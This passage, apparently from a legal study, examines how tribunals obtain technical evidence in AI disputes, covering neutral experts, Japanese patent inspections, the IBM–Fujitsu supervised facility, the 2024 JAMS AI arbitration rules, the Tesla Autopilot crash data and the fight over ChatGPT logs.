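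The defendant sees the inspector's report first and has two weeks to ask the court to keep parts of it from the patent owner. While deciding, the judge can show the disputed parts to the patent owner's lawyer without the defendant's consent, but not to the patent owner itself. If the defendant refuses the inspection without good reason, the court may accept the patent owner's version of the fact in dispute. Court officers can assist the inspector but cannot force their way in.

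No official figures seem to exist on how many inspections Japanese courts have ordered. A low number could mean that the four conditions are too strict, but it could also mean that parties are agreeing to inspections without an order. Under the Tokyo guide, judges are expected to look for a voluntary arrangement first, and a defendant who expects the court to order an inspection may prefer to let the other side's lawyer see the machine on agreed terms.

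The procedure has two large gaps for AI disputes. It applies only to patent cases, so somebody suing over a harmful answer could not use it. It also covers only the other party's documents and equipment, so it would not bind an outside company that held the model's weights, just as an order from arbitrators would not. Another limit is that an inspector sees the system as it is on the day of the visit. In a factory, the inspector may be able to tell from the manuals that somebody has turned down the spray pressure before the visit. An AI inspector would need dated records to show that the current model was the one that caused the loss.

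### The case against a single neutral

These systems differ most in how far the parties can check the neutral's work.

| Neutral | Role | Can the parties see the advice or findings? | Can they question the neutral? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule 706 expert | Gives evidence | Yes | Yes, before and during the trial |
| English scientific adviser | Advises the judge | Yes, if there is a written report | No |
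| German or Unified Patent Court technical judge | Votes on the decision | Only through the court's reasons and any preliminary view | No |
| Chinese technical investigation officer | Advises the judges | No | No |
| Japanese inspector | Collects evidence | Yes, apart from protected secrets | As a witness, though the inspector may refuse to reveal secrets |

A neutral expert may still hold a disputed scientific view. Some AI researchers, for example, treat the reasoning a model writes before answering as good evidence of why it gave that answer, while others think it is often misleading. An expert from the first group might read the reasoning, name a cause and see no need for an experiment. If the judge hears from no other expert, he or she may never learn that the method is controversial.

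Private advice is harder still to correct. A model's answers can vary even when its temperature, a setting that controls randomness, is zero, because of how the hardware processes many requests together. If an adviser privately tells a judge that the answers never vary at zero, the judge may conclude that an expert who could not reproduce a harmful answer has disproved the claim. Either party's expert could easily correct the adviser, but only if they knew what the adviser had said. Cecil and Willging found that American judges often spoke privately with the experts they appointed, though usually with the parties' consent.

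A neutral expert's mistakes are also more likely to affect the outcome than a hired expert's. The same survey found that appointed experts strongly influenced the outcome of cases, and one judge said, "To appoint an expert is to decide the case." A judge who appoints an expert because the technology is too difficult is poorly placed to notice when the expert is wrong. Juries may defer too. In *Monolithic v O2 Micro* (2009), an American appeals court let a trial judge tell the jury that an expert was independent, as long as the judge also told them not to give the opinion extra weight for that reason. It is doubtful that jurors can follow such an instruction.

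Defenders of neutrals can answer much of this by pointing to procedures that disclose the advice to the parties. In *The Bow Spring* (2004), a ship collision case, the English Court of Appeal said that judges should tell the parties what they had asked their nautical assessors and what the assessors had answered, so that the lawyers could comment before the decision. The same practice would have exposed the mistake about temperature. A court can also let the parties question the adviser. Both safeguards worked on Kearl's report, in which Oracle and Google each found a different weakness. If he had advised Alsup privately, nobody outside the judge's chambers could have challenged the comparison with a magazine.

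Courts can also appoint a panel, for the same reason that the Sachs protocol uses two experts. The Federal Judicial Center, the research body of the American federal courts, has studied independent panels in lawsuits over silicone breast implants. One panel had four scientists from different fields. They examined whether implants caused immune system disease and gave evidence that the parties could challenge.

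These safeguards work best when each party also pays for its own expert. That may be reasonable in a dispute over $6 billion, but a small company suing over a deleted database might have to choose between a single neutral expert and none.

A single neutral expert seems safest when others can check the answer by repeating the work, such as measuring the pressure of a spray or how often a model gives a particular wrong answer. When the question is why the model gives that answer, specialists may disagree about the method itself, so the tribunal has more reason to hear opposing views.

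### What patent arbitration adds

Companies can also agree to arbitrate a patent dispute. In a chapter of Rovine's (2015) *Contemporary Issues in International Arbitration and Mediation*, Gary Benton and Rachel Koch imagine Apple and Samsung arbitrating their patent dispute. The two companies had started more than 50 lawsuits around the world, and Benton and Koch argue that a single arbitration would have been quicker and produced a better-reasoned decision. Benton founded an arbitration centre, so he has an interest in this conclusion. Their scenario also assumes that the two competitors would agree to arbitrate during what the chapter calls a war for market share.

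The arbitration rules of the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), a United Nations agency, include several provisions for technical disputes. A party that wants to rely on an experiment must give notice of its purpose, method and results. The other party can then ask for the experiment to be repeated in its presence. If the arbitrators think the request is justified, they set a timetable. In an AI case, these rules would stop an expert from running a prompt 500 times and reporting only the most striking failures. If both parties agree, the arbitrators can also have them write a joint introduction to the technology.

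The WIPO rules on site visits and experts appointed by the arbitrators resemble the IBA rules, but under the WIPO rules the parties can also agree that such an expert's opinion will be conclusive on a particular issue.

In exceptional cases, the arbitrators can appoint a confidentiality adviser to examine a trade secret. The adviser can also act as an expert and report on specific questions without revealing the secret to the other party or even the arbitrators. A developer might accept this more readily than showing its training data to a customer's expert. But nobody else in the case could check the adviser's reading of the data, so the risks of relying on a single neutral would be especially high. An adviser would be better suited to a narrow question, such as whether the training data included a certain document, than to an inquiry into why the model misbehaved.

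### Who could be neutral about a frontier model

All these arrangements require people who understand the technology and are independent of the parties. Such people are hard to find for frontier models, the most capable AI systems, because only a few companies build these models. Many outside specialists have worked for one of these companies, hold its shares, receive its grants or use its models free for research, and others may hope to work there.

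A tribunal that rejected everyone with such a link might have very few candidates left. American courts have been more flexible. In the breast implant litigation, one appointed expert had organised a conference that a defendant partly paid for, and had discussed running a clinical study for a defendant. The judge considered all the facts and kept the expert. Alsup asked whether Kearl's other work had committed him to any opinion on the disputed matters. That seems a useful question for AI cases too. A researcher who once received free access to a developer's models has a link worth disclosing, but one who tested the disputed model before its release and found it safe would be judging their own work.

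But that test could miss a more general loyalty to the industry. Experiments on the allegiance effect have studied experts hired by one side in a particular case, so they do not show how years of grants or the hope of a job might affect a researcher's opinion of a developer.

Many disputes will not need a specialist in frontier AI. An experienced software engineer can compare versions of a system prompt, follow an agent's commands through the logs or check whether a database returned an old record. Outsiders can also learn an unfamiliar product if they have time and access, as Barr's team did with Toyota's engine software. Universities and government institutes have people who can design a fair test of a model's behaviour. Some developers publish their models' weights, so researchers can practise on those models without asking permission.

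Neutral experts are likely to be scarcest when a case depends on how a particular model was trained or how its weights produce its behavior. The developer's staff know which data they used and what problems they saw, though even they may not be able to explain why the model gave a particular answer. In such cases, a tribunal could appoint two experts with ties to different companies and require them to disclose those ties, instead of searching for one expert with none.

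## Supervised inspection in arbitration: IBM v Fujitsu and the JAMS rules for AI disputes

A Japanese court can send a neutral inspector to examine a company's secret process during a patent lawsuit. Arbitrators can set up a longer-lasting arrangement if the parties give them the power. In 1987 two arbitrators ruled that Fujitsu could read IBM's source code in a supervised facility and take away only certain facts about it. The AI dispute rules of JAMS (2024), an American arbitration and mediation provider, also require any expert inspection to take place in a secured environment, but the party under inspection sets up that environment.

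The IBM dispute was about copying rather than why software had failed, but it is relevant because Fujitsu needed information from a rival's confidential software, and IBM had reason to fear that Fujitsu would learn more than it needed. A developer will have the same fear about an expert who wants to examine its model.

### The quarrel over compatible software

In the 1960s IBM introduced the System/360, a family of computers that shared one operating system, the software that manages a computer's resources and runs its other programs. Customers could move their programs to a larger IBM machine without rewriting them, and they invested heavily in programs written for IBM's system. A rival had a much better chance of winning those customers if its machines ran the same programs. Fujitsu began developing compatible machines in 1971 and shipped its own operating system in 1976. Stork (1987),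 in *The Use of Arbitration in Copyright Disputes*, points out that IBM registered no copyright in its operating systems until 1978, so the earlier versions were in the public domain.

In October 1982 IBM accused Fujitsu of copying. Fujitsu replied that it had designed its own system and had used only IBM technology that anyone was free to use. The companies settled in July 1983. Fujitsu made no admission, but it paid a lump sum and agreed to pay licence fees, and the two companies promised to exchange some technical information. The agreement did not clearly define which IBM material Fujitsu could use to develop software, so another dispute was likely. It contained an arbitration clause, which IBM invoked in July 1985.

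IBM chose John Jones, a computer systems expert and retired railway executive, as an arbitrator. Fujitsu chose Robert Mnookin, a Stanford law professor who specialised in dispute resolution. The first hearings resembled a trial, with six to ten lawyers on each side and 25 to 40 company officers. They made little progress, so the parties brought fewer people. A computer science professor gave the arbitrators a four-day introduction to the technology, and the companies held their own seminars.

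The arbitrators decided not to analyse each of the hundreds of programs in dispute. In February 1987 the companies gave them the power to impose a licence, which let them decide what Fujitsu could use in future and what it should pay without first establishing which lines it had copied. They issued their opinion and order on 15 September 1987, 26 months after IBM's demand.

The American Arbitration Association, which administered the case, said it had made no finding of improper conduct by Fujitsu, according to Tech Monitor. In 1988 it became public that IBM would receive $833 million in total, including what Fujitsu had paid since 1983. Fujitsu had not admitted to stealing in the 1983 settlement, and the arbitrators had not found that it stole anything, although an analyst quoted in TIME's *Intellectual Property* called the outcome a masterstroke because IBM had made its main rival admit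 to stealing. The order solved the companies' commercial problem without establishing what Fujitsu had done. Most people harmed by an AI system could not accept that kind of outcome, because they need a finding about the cause to win damages.

### Inside the secured facility

The arbitrators wanted Fujitsu to keep its software compatible without copying IBM's design, so they let it learn interface information, which describes what a program does but not how it does it. For example, a payroll program might send the operating system a request to open a file. Fujitsu needed to know the form of the request and the reply the operating system had to return, but not how IBM's code found the file on the disk.

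Fujitsu set up the facility in Japan. The arbitrators approved it and appointed Eisuke Ikuta as its independent administrator. Stork and Tech Monitor describe a procedure with five steps:

1. Fujitsu requested particular manuals and source code, and IBM delivered them to the facility. IBM did not have to deliver a program before its general release.
2. Specified Fujitsu employees, who did no other work on software development, read the material inside.
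3. They copied the interface information that the arbitrators had specified onto forms called survey sheets. They could not record a program's detailed design or the connections between its internal parts.
4. Neutral staff checked that the sheets followed the arbitrators' instructions before anyone took them out.
5. A separate group of Fujitsu developers wrote compatible software from the approved sheets, and Fujitsu could use the information on them without fear of a claim from IBM.

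Under the 1987 order, an independent supervisor and the arbitrators would also decide what material went into the facility. The arbitrators could penalise either company for breaking the rules. The facility was due to close in January 1996, but the arbitrators kept the power to settle software disputes between the companies until November 2002. In that respect they resembled a standing dispute board on a construction project.

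The survey sheets described what IBM's programs did but not how they did it. An investigation of an AI system would need a different rule about what to release, because someone suing over an AI system usually knows what it did and wants to know why. A tribunal could keep the neutral check but tell the staff to release findings about the cause and withhold the material they are based on.

Suppose an AI purchasing agent orders 1,000 printers for a company that asked for ten. Inside the facility, an expert runs the original request 200 times with the system prompt in use on the day of the order and 200 times with the previous one. On the survey sheet, the expert might report that the agent made the mistake 62 times with the newer prompt and twice with the older one, and give the date of each prompt and the model version. The tribunal would have good evidence that the change of prompt mattered,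 without the prompts or the weights leaving the facility. If the legal argument depended on the exact wording of one instruction, the lawyers could ask to see only that line.

### How far others can copy it

Stork doubted that many companies would follow IBM and Fujitsu. Most opponents in a copyright dispute have no contract with each other, so no clause requires them to arbitrate, and the side that expects to win has little reason to accept a compromise. The lack of a contract should be less of an obstacle in AI disputes, because a business that buys an AI system usually has a contract with the seller. Cost is a bigger obstacle. IBM and Fujitsu reportedly spent millions of dollars on lawyers, and Fujitsu was to pay up to $51 million a year for access to new IBM programs.

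The arbitrators also had powers well beyond ordinary dispute resolution. Bühring-Uhle (1991), in *The IBM – Fujitsu Arbitration*, notes that the companies asked them to design a regime for the next ten years. Arbitrators hearing a claim for a single loss would not need a facility that lasted for years, and might need only a secure computer and a neutral engineer for a few weeks.

Arbitrators do not normally publish their opinions, so it is hard to judge how well the checks worked or how other arbitrators have handled secret software. IBM and Fujitsu authorised publication in this case, partly because Fujitsu wanted to reassure its customers, but they kept many details confidential. Yamaji (2002), who managed Fujitsu's legal and industry relations, said in a talk that confidentiality makes it easier to disclose secrets in arbitration than in court. His slides also listed a drawback of arbitration,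 that parties find it hard to predict the result without published precedents.

### The JAMS rules

JAMS announced its AI rules in April 2024. They govern disputes about AI systems, not the use of AI by arbitrators. The law firm White & Case, in *JAMS unveils new arbitration rules for artificial intelligence disputes*, calls them the first such rules from any dispute resolution provider. JAMS revised them on 14 June 2024, and its website still carried that version in July 2026.

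The April rules applied only if the parties had agreed to use them. The June revision can also apply to an AI-related dispute that JAMS administers when the parties have not chosen any rules. A customer whose contract only sends disputes to JAMS could therefore come under the AI rules without having chosen them.

Under Rule 16.1(b), a party only has to make its AI system and "related materials" available for inspection by one or more experts, in a secured environment that the party sets up. Related materials include hardware, software, models and training data. The party does not have to hand any of this over to the other side, and the opposing party and its lawyers have to rely on what the experts find.

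The experts may not "transmit or remove any produced materials or information" from the secured environment. Read literally, this would stop an expert from reporting anything. Arbitrators will presumably read it more narrowly, since the same rule provides for experts to write reports and testify. But Rule 16.1 does not specify what an expert may write down or who decides. At Fujitsu's facility, the survey sheets served that purpose.

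The two versions differ most on neutral experts. In the April text that JAMS (2024) first issued, the parties had to agree on any expert who would give an opinion on an AI system, and the arbitrator chose one if they could not. That expert could only answer the arbitrator's questions in a written report and testify at the hearing. The law firm Baker Botts, in *JAMS Introduces Specialized Rules for Resolving AI Disputes*, thought this would avoid a dispute between opposing experts on the key technical issues.

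The lawyer Sam Winter-Barker was more critical in *JAMS Publishes Artificial Intelligence Arbitration Rules, but Are They Fit for Purpose?* (2024). He argued that parties often need to discuss technical issues with their own experts while preparing a case, and that an arbitrator would have to understand the technology well enough to ask the right questions.

The June text dropped the requirement. The arbitrator now designates an expert only if the parties jointly ask for one, and Rule 16.1 doesn't stop either side from using its own. JAMS gave no reason in its summary of the revisions. The change is easy to miss. Winter-Barker's article, published two weeks after the revision, discussed the April rule, as did Practical Law's *JAMS AI Arbitration Rules and Protective Order*, a 2025 overview.

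If the parties ask for a neutral expert, the arbitrator looks first at a list that JAMS keeps. The parties split the expert's cost equally, though the arbitrator can later make one side pay more. In the report, the expert answers only the arbitrator's questions, so the wording of those questions matters, as it did in the Horizon trial. An arbitrator who asked only whether the model's weights were faulty might never hear that the expert suspected the system prompt. The arbitrator could avoid this by adding a final question about any other possible cause.

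### The protective order

A standard protective order with two levels of secrecy also applies unless the parties agree on another. A party's employees can see the other side's "confidential" documents if they reasonably need them for the case. They generally cannot see "highly confidential" documents, which contain trade secrets or other private technical and commercial information. Those go to the lawyers, the experts, the arbitrator and a few others.

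The higher level protects developers, but it can keep evidence from the people best able to interpret it. The printer company's engineers know how they configured the purchasing agent, so if they could read the developer's list of recent changes, they might recognise the one that affected them. Their outside expert may not know the configuration well enough to notice it. The order lets a party challenge a secrecy label, first in talks with the other side and then before the arbitrator, so the company's lawyers could try to have the list moved to the lower level.

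Anyone who receives documents in the case can use them only for that case. Within seven days after the case and any appeals end, each party must return or destroy the other's confidential material, although its lawyers may keep archive copies of some papers, including expert reports. Another customer who suffered the same fault would probably have to pay for a new investigation.

### Applying the rules to a failed agent

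Suppose the printer company brings a claim against the operator of the purchasing agent. The operator changed the system prompt at two o'clock, and the agent placed the order five minutes later. The company blames the new prompt. The operator replies that the new prompt had not yet reached all its servers, and that the agent was still using the old one when it placed this order.

The answer may depend on a time and a version number. But under Rule 16.1(d), the parties do not have to produce metadata other than email headers unless the other side shows a "compelling need". The operator could therefore produce a searchable copy of the conversation without the time, model version or prompt version. The company could argue that these fields are part of the log's content, not metadata, or that it has a compelling need for them. Either argument might succeed, but Rule 16.1 does not define "metadata"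 or "compelling need".

The same test applies to backups. If the operator has overwritten the old prompt, the only surviving copy may be on a backup server, and the company must show a compelling need to get it. The company may have to explain what the records would prove before it has seen them. The best time to raise this is the preliminary conference, where the arbitrator can vary the limits after discussing them with the parties.

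Winter-Barker found it unclear whether "related materials" would include OpenAI's internal communications about ChatGPT. If the term does include them, only experts can read them. A claimant's lawyers would find it much harder to cross-examine an AI developer's engineers if they could not read the engineers' messages and bug reports, the equivalent of Fujitsu's notes on Horizon faults.

Time is also short. The arbitrator must normally set deadlines no later than 75 days after the preliminary conference for gathering documents and factual evidence, and no later than 105 days for expert evidence. The hearing should start within 60 days of the first deadline, which means by day 135 at the latest. If the operator delivers its last logs on day 75, the experts have 30 days to test the agent.

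Michael Barr's team had access to Toyota's engine code for about 18 months, more than five times as long as the whole 105 days. Comparing two system prompts might take only a week, but searching for the effects of faulty training data could take much longer. The arbitrator can extend the deadlines for good cause, so an expert should explain early what the tests involve and how long they will take.

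An operator that knows its prompt was to blame has little reason to join a request for a neutral expert. If it refused, the printer company could still use its own expert, but would have to pay for one itself, at least until the arbitrator allocated the costs. If the company could not afford to, perhaps nobody would inspect the agent. Under the April text, refusing would have achieved little, because the arbitrator could have chosen an expert anyway.

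An innocent operator might also refuse, for fear that a single expert would make a mistake, so the arbitrator should not treat a refusal as an admission. The IBA rules offer a better solution, because they let a tribunal appoint an expert without both parties' consent. A JAMS arbitrator might be able to do this under a general power to alter the Rule 16.1 procedures for good cause, but the operator would object that JAMS deliberately required a joint request for such appointments.

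If the agent runs on another company's model, the arbitrator can subpoena that company's documents where the law allows, but the subpoena might not let an expert test the model.

### Whether the rules suit AI disputes

Defenders of the rules emphasise secrecy first. White & Case say the safeguards stop a party from using an arbitration to obtain its opponent's trade secrets. O'Neal and Artigliere write in *Pioneering Dispute Resolution* that people involved in AI disputes are particularly concerned about the confidentiality of their systems and algorithms. A developer that trusted the arrangements might resist inspection less and disclose more to the experts. This is plausible, though a developer with something to hide would also welcome strong secrecy.

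Speed reduces legal costs. It can also improve the evidence, because developers replace their models often and an early inspection is more likely to find the disputed version still available. If the parties cannot agree on an arbitrator, JAMS proposes only people it has approved for technical disputes, subject to availability, so the arbitrator is more likely to understand the evidence quickly. *Evolving AI and arbitration legal practices*, a Daily Journal article by one of the people who developed the rules, says existing forms of private dispute resolution are largely ill-equipped for AI cases.

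The best answer to most of the criticisms is that the arbitrator can alter any of the Rule 16.1 procedures for good cause, and the parties can replace them by agreement. A sensible arbitrator would probably order the operator to produce the time and version number of the printer order.

Even so, the claimant has to ask for an exception to get some of the most basic evidence in an AI case, apparently because JAMS adapted an older procedure. Winter-Barker explains that Rule 16.1 is almost identical to JAMS's existing rule for expedited cases, apart from the inspection provisions and the protective order. Limits on metadata and backups save money in an ordinary contract dispute, where the text of an email usually matters more than which software version sent it. In an AI dispute the version may be the main issue, so JAMS could require the operator to produce logs unless it shows why it should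 not.

The definition of AI is also a problem because it covers any machine-based system that can complete tasks that "would otherwise require cognition". Winter-Barker points out that this could include a computer that merely stores information. A party might then claim that its ordinary accounting database is an AI system that only experts may inspect.

JAMS requires parties and their lawyers to keep the details of an arbitration confidential, with a few exceptions, so the public may not learn how inspections under these rules went, and JAMS's competitors will find it hard to learn from them. The ICDR, the international division of the American Arbitration Association, has set up a working group on technology, life sciences and intellectual property disputes and circulated draft results of a survey on how to resolve them. A survey can collect users' opinions of supervised inspection, but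 those opinions would be more informative if people could read about actual inspections.

### Who controls the room

The two regimes give control to opposite sides.

| | IBM–Fujitsu facility | JAMS rules, June 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Who sets it up | Fujitsu, which wanted to read the software | The party whose system the experts will inspect |
| Who supervises it | An independent administrator | Rule 16.1 provides for no independent supervisor |
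| Who can read the material | Specified Fujitsu staff who did no other software development | Experts |
| What can leave | Interface information on survey sheets, after a check | No materials or information, on a literal reading |
| How long access lasts | Until January 1996 | Up to 105 days after the preliminary conference, unless the arbitrator extends it |

Control of the room matters more for an AI model than it did for IBM's manuals and code, because Fujitsu's staff mainly had to read, whereas an expert examining an AI model often needs to run it many times. The party that controls the room can decide which version to load, which tools to install and how much computing power to provide. It could load a corrected version by mistake, or allow too few tests. If a fault appears in one run in 100, an expert limited to 20 runs has about an 18 per cent chance of seeing it, compared with about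 95 per cent for 300 runs.

The developer's staff might also be able to watch the tests. If they can see every prompt the opposing expert tries, they will learn the other side's theory before they receive the report, and their own expert can prepare an answer. The developer would not have the same advantage if an independent administrator kept the record of the tests.

An arbitrator could combine the two systems by leaving the model on the developer's computers and appointing a neutral administrator to supervise the inspection. The administrator would record which model version, prompt and settings the developer had loaded, keep each side's test records private, and check the experts' notes for trade secrets before releasing them. If the developer objected to a note, the arbitrator would decide whether to release it, perhaps under the higher level of the protective order.

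This administrator would probably be easier to find than a neutral expert on the cause of the failure, because checking version numbers and removing trade secrets from a table of results does not require a theory about why the model misbehaved. The opposing experts could still disagree about the cause, but they would be arguing about tests on the same system. A cautious administrator might withhold too much, so the experts should be able to appeal quickly to the arbitrator.

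Fujitsu's facility also separated the readers from the developers, because engineers cannot forget a good idea they have read. The JAMS protective order limits how experts may use what they learn, but Rule 16.1 does not stop an expert from inspecting one developer's training methods and then working for its competitor. An arbitrator could forbid such work for a year or two, but many specialists would then refuse the appointment, and few people in the field are independent of the large developers already. The restriction seems worthwhile only when the expert will see weights, training data or training methods. An engineer who reads only a week's logs and two versions of a system prompt presents much less risk.

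The parties would find it easier to agree on these details before anything went wrong. JAMS enforces procedures that the parties have agreed in writing, so a contract could name an administrator, list the records to keep and give both sides' experts enough computing time to repeat a failure. A hospital or bank buying a large system could negotiate such terms, but a small customer such as PocketOS would probably have to accept whatever its supplier offered.

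## Who holds the records: the Tesla crash trial and the fight over chatbot logs

Under the JAMS rules, the owner of an AI system sets up the room where experts inspect it. The owner usually also controls the logs, and may delete them before anyone appoints an expert. In *Benavides v Tesla*, a federal case in Miami, Tesla said for years that it did not have the record of a fatal crash. In a copyright case in New York, news publishers accuse OpenAI of deleting billions of ChatGPT conversations they needed as evidence.

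### The missing record of a crash

On the evening of 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida. He said he was using Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, when he dropped his phone and looked away to find it. Carrier Management reports that the car went through an intersection at about 62 mph. It crashed where a young couple were standing beside their parked truck, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and severely injuring Dillon Angulo.

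The car had stored what its cameras detected in a file called a collision snapshot. Citing court documents, Thadani and Siddiqui report in *Tesla said it didn’t have key data in a fatal crash* that the car sent this file to Tesla's servers immediately after the crash. Tesla's headquarters confirmed receipt, and the car then marked its own copy for deletion, as Teslas routinely did. A member of the Autopilot team testified that somebody at Tesla probably deleted the server copy later.

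About two months after the crash, a police investigator took two of the car's computers to a Tesla service centre. A technician copied some data onto a thumb drive and told him the data was corrupted. The technician later said he had never switched on the Autopilot computer, which held the snapshot. Tesla withdrew his account after finding evidence that contradicted it. An expert for the plaintiffs testified that switching on the computer could start a software update and put the snapshot at risk.

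By 2024 the plaintiffs were preparing for trial without the snapshot. In a last attempt to find it, they got the computers back from the police and hired a hacker known as greentheonly, who had spent years taking Autopilot computers apart. Tesla suggested switching on the Autopilot computer to see what it held. The hacker objected that this could destroy the evidence, and after long negotiations the two sides agreed on terms for him to extract the data himself. That October he opened a forensic copy, an exact duplicate of the computer's storage, and within minutes found the data marked for deletion and Tesla's confirmation that it had received the data.

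Tesla later told the court that the data had been on its servers all along, which is hard to reconcile with the testimony about deletion. Its lawyer said the company had been "clumsy" but had hidden nothing.

The jury saw a video that the hacker had made from the recovered data. The car detected a vehicle about 170 feet away and then a pedestrian about 116 feet away, but planned a path straight through the parked truck. The plaintiffs' lawyer said the car had failed to warn McGee that the road was ending. Tesla's lawyer said the same video proved that McGee had plenty of time to react if he had been watching.

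At 62 mph a car covers about 91 feet a second, so it detected the pedestrian roughly 1.3 seconds before reaching her. Nobody could have stopped in that time, though an attentive driver might have seen the end of the road much earlier. The recovered data therefore showed the jury what the system had detected and when, but not whether Tesla should have let Autopilot run on that road at all.

In August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33 per cent responsible for the crash. Autoblog's *Tesla Fails to Overturn $243 Million Verdict in Fatal Autopilot Crash* lists the damages as $19.5 million for Benavides Leon's estate, $23.1 million for Angulo and $200 million in punitive damages. The first two sums are Tesla's share of losses that the jury put at about $129 million. McGee had settled separately.

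The punitive damages make up more than four-fifths of the award, and the fight over the data may have influenced them. A person familiar with Tesla's thinking told Thadani and Siddiqui that the fight probably had a "significant impact on the verdict". But juries don't give reasons, and this one had also heard a lot about how Tesla marketed Autopilot.

Judge Beth Bloom found insufficient evidence that Tesla had intentionally withheld the data, but she ordered it to repay what the plaintiffs had spent on retrieving it, a small sum compared with the verdict. In February 2026 she refused to overturn the verdict, saying that the evidence "more than supported" it. Carrier Management expected Tesla to appeal. Tesla could have settled for $60 million, according to Fortune (2025).

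The plaintiffs were lucky that the police still had the computers after five years. The hacker says Tesla has since tightened its controls and he could not extract the data from a car that crashed today. A chatbot company's customer is in an even weaker position, because the model runs on the company's servers and there is usually no device to copy.

### The order to stop deleting

The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023, and other publishers later brought similar claims. They say that OpenAI copied their articles to train its models and that ChatGPT repeats them to users. OpenAI says that copyright law's fair use doctrine protects the training. ChatGPT's logs could show how often it reproduces an article, but OpenAI was deleting some of them. Willison notes in *OpenAI slams court order to save all ChatGPT logs, including deleted chats* that OpenAI normally kept temporary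 chats, and the outputs it sent to paying customers' software, for 30 days.

On 13 May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to stop deleting its output logs and to store separately any it would normally have erased. The order covered conversations that users had chosen to delete, and OpenAI told the court this was an "unprecedented" violation of privacy, according to Law360's *OpenAI* (2025).

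Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order in June. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025) reports that he thought it a "permissible inference" that some users delete chats because they are using ChatGPT to infringe copyright. People delete chats for many other reasons, so this is weak evidence of how much infringement the deleted chats contained. It is a better reason to preserve chats until someone can check them, because deletion, unlike preservation, could not be reversed. In October 2025 the court ended the general duty to save new logs, but OpenAI had to keep the logs it had already saved under the order.

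### Twenty million conversations

The publishers had to fight both to make OpenAI keep its logs and to make it hand them over. They first asked for a sample of 120 million conversations from December 2022 to November 2024. OpenAI objected to the cost and proposed 20 million, which the publishers accepted as a start. OpenAI then refused to hand over all 20 million.

OpenAI's main objection was privacy. It also argued that most of the conversations had nothing to do with the publishers' articles, and that it should produce only the relevant ones. The publishers pointed to a similar case in which Anthropic had agreed to produce five million prompts and answers. OpenAI (2025) replied that Anthropic had volunteered them, so no judge in that case had ruled on whether a company must hand over an unfiltered sample. The publishers, filing jointly as News Plaintiffs (2025), called the privacy objection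 a pretext.

Judge Wang ordered OpenAI to produce all 20 million ChatGPT logs in November 2025. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Fails to Halt Disclosure of 20 Million ChatGPT Logs* (2025) reports that she refused to reconsider in December because OpenAI had not shown how its users were at risk. OpenAI was removing identifying details, and a protective order restricted who could see the logs. Judge Stein agreed with her in January 2026. He thought users had a weaker privacy interest in conversations they voluntarily shared with OpenAI than people have in calls wiretapped by police.

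An unfiltered sample helps the side that receives it. If OpenAI had chosen the relevant conversations, the publishers would have had to trust its search, and they could not have calculated how common copying was without knowing how many conversations contained none.

OpenAI had run the sample that arrived on 15 December through an AI tool that made more than 19 billion redactions, roughly a thousand per conversation, and Judge Wang called the result "unusable". OpenAI delivered a more readable version on 22 January 2026, a week before the deadline for gathering evidence. In March the judge ordered it to produce 88 million more logs, generated before OpenAI introduced a filter to block copied articles, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026).

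### The motion for sanctions

In July 2026 the publishers asked the court to punish OpenAI. In their motion (News Plaintiffs, 2026), they rely mainly on the second deposition of Vincent Monaco, an OpenAI employee who had given the court five sworn declarations. OpenAI had said for two years that it could not readily search its logs for the publishers' articles. According to the motion, Monaco admitted in April 2026 that OpenAI could search them, and that it already held more than 80 million conversations with identifying details removed. OpenAI had collected most of these by June 2023, months before the Times sued.

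The publishers also allege that OpenAI:

- deleted billions of conversations after the Times sued, and compressed tens of billions more, which made them unsearchable
- went on deleting after the order of May 2025, including more than a million conversations already chosen for the sample
- replaced those conversations, and another 731,402 that it said it had lost to a processing error, with others.

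The publishers' expert thinks these changes made the sample less representative, with too small a share of conversations in which ChatGPT fetched articles from the web before answering. If so, the replacements would tend to hide one of the kinds of copying at issue.

An OpenAI spokesperson called the accusations "blatantly false" and accused the Times of invading the privacy of people not involved in the case, in a statement carried on the First Amendment site of MTSU, a university in Tennessee. In its formal answer in August, OpenAI said the publishers were trying to "rewrite history" and wanted an "end run around proving their case", according to MLex's *OpenAI says news outlets’ sanctions motion seeks to ‘rewrite history’* (2026). It also said it had spent millions of dollars on one of the largest productions of evidence in American legal history. OpenAI had argued earlier that the 80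 million conversations came from the same source as the sample and were less representative.

The motion gives only the publishers' side, and the public version redacts much of Monaco's testimony, so outsiders cannot check whether he admitted as much as the publishers say. Judge Wang had already found that Monaco was badly prepared for his first deposition and that OpenAI's lawyers had obstructed it. No ruling on the July motion seems to have appeared by early December 2026.

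### What carries over to a dispute about misbehaviour

The publishers need to know what ChatGPT did across billions of other people's conversations. Someone suing over a harmful answer or a deleted database usually needs the log of only one session, which they can identify by account and time. The privacy objection mostly doesn't apply to them, because they are asking for their own conversation. It does apply if they want other users' logs to show that the fault was common or that the developer knew about it.

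Deletion causes the same difficulty here. In American law, the duty to preserve evidence begins when a party knows, or should know, that the evidence may matter in a lawsuit. If a company deletes logs after 30 days and the customer discovers the loss on day 40, the log may be gone before the duty arises. A customer who suspects a failure should therefore write to the company at once, especially as some kinds of evidence disappear much sooner than others. The message should name the account and the times, and ask the company to keep the prompts and version records as well as the conversation.

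A tribunal should also be careful with a developer's account of what it can search, because the developer may have privately investigated a failure long before telling the other side that an investigation would be too expensive. The tribunal could ask early for a witness who has worked with the logs and for a list of the searches and tests the developer has already run on them.

OpenAI's control of the inspection caused trouble here too. The publishers' experts inspected the training data on the company's machines in San Francisco. The publishers say OpenAI refused to install some of their software and shut down searches that were still running. In November 2024, OpenAI engineers erased the experts' programs and results from one machine. A neutral administrator who kept a separate copy of the work could have prevented that loss, whatever caused it.

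O'Brien and Noveck (2026), in *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI*, report that the Times has spent more than $28 million on lawsuits against AI companies. A small business that could not spend this much would have to rely on a narrow request and an early order.

### A sample chosen by a neutral statistician

In Sony Music's copyright suit against Udio, whose AI system generates songs, the two companies have cooperated more on sampling. Bot Mutiny's *Udio Must Give Sony a Sample of Its Prompt Logs* (2026), which quotes the court docket, says they jointly hired a neutral statistician to help them obtain a representative sample of Udio's logs. On 1 December 2026, Judge Jeannette Vargas ordered Udio to produce the sample by 18 December. Neither the order nor the companies' letter gives the sample's size or explains how the statistician will choose it.

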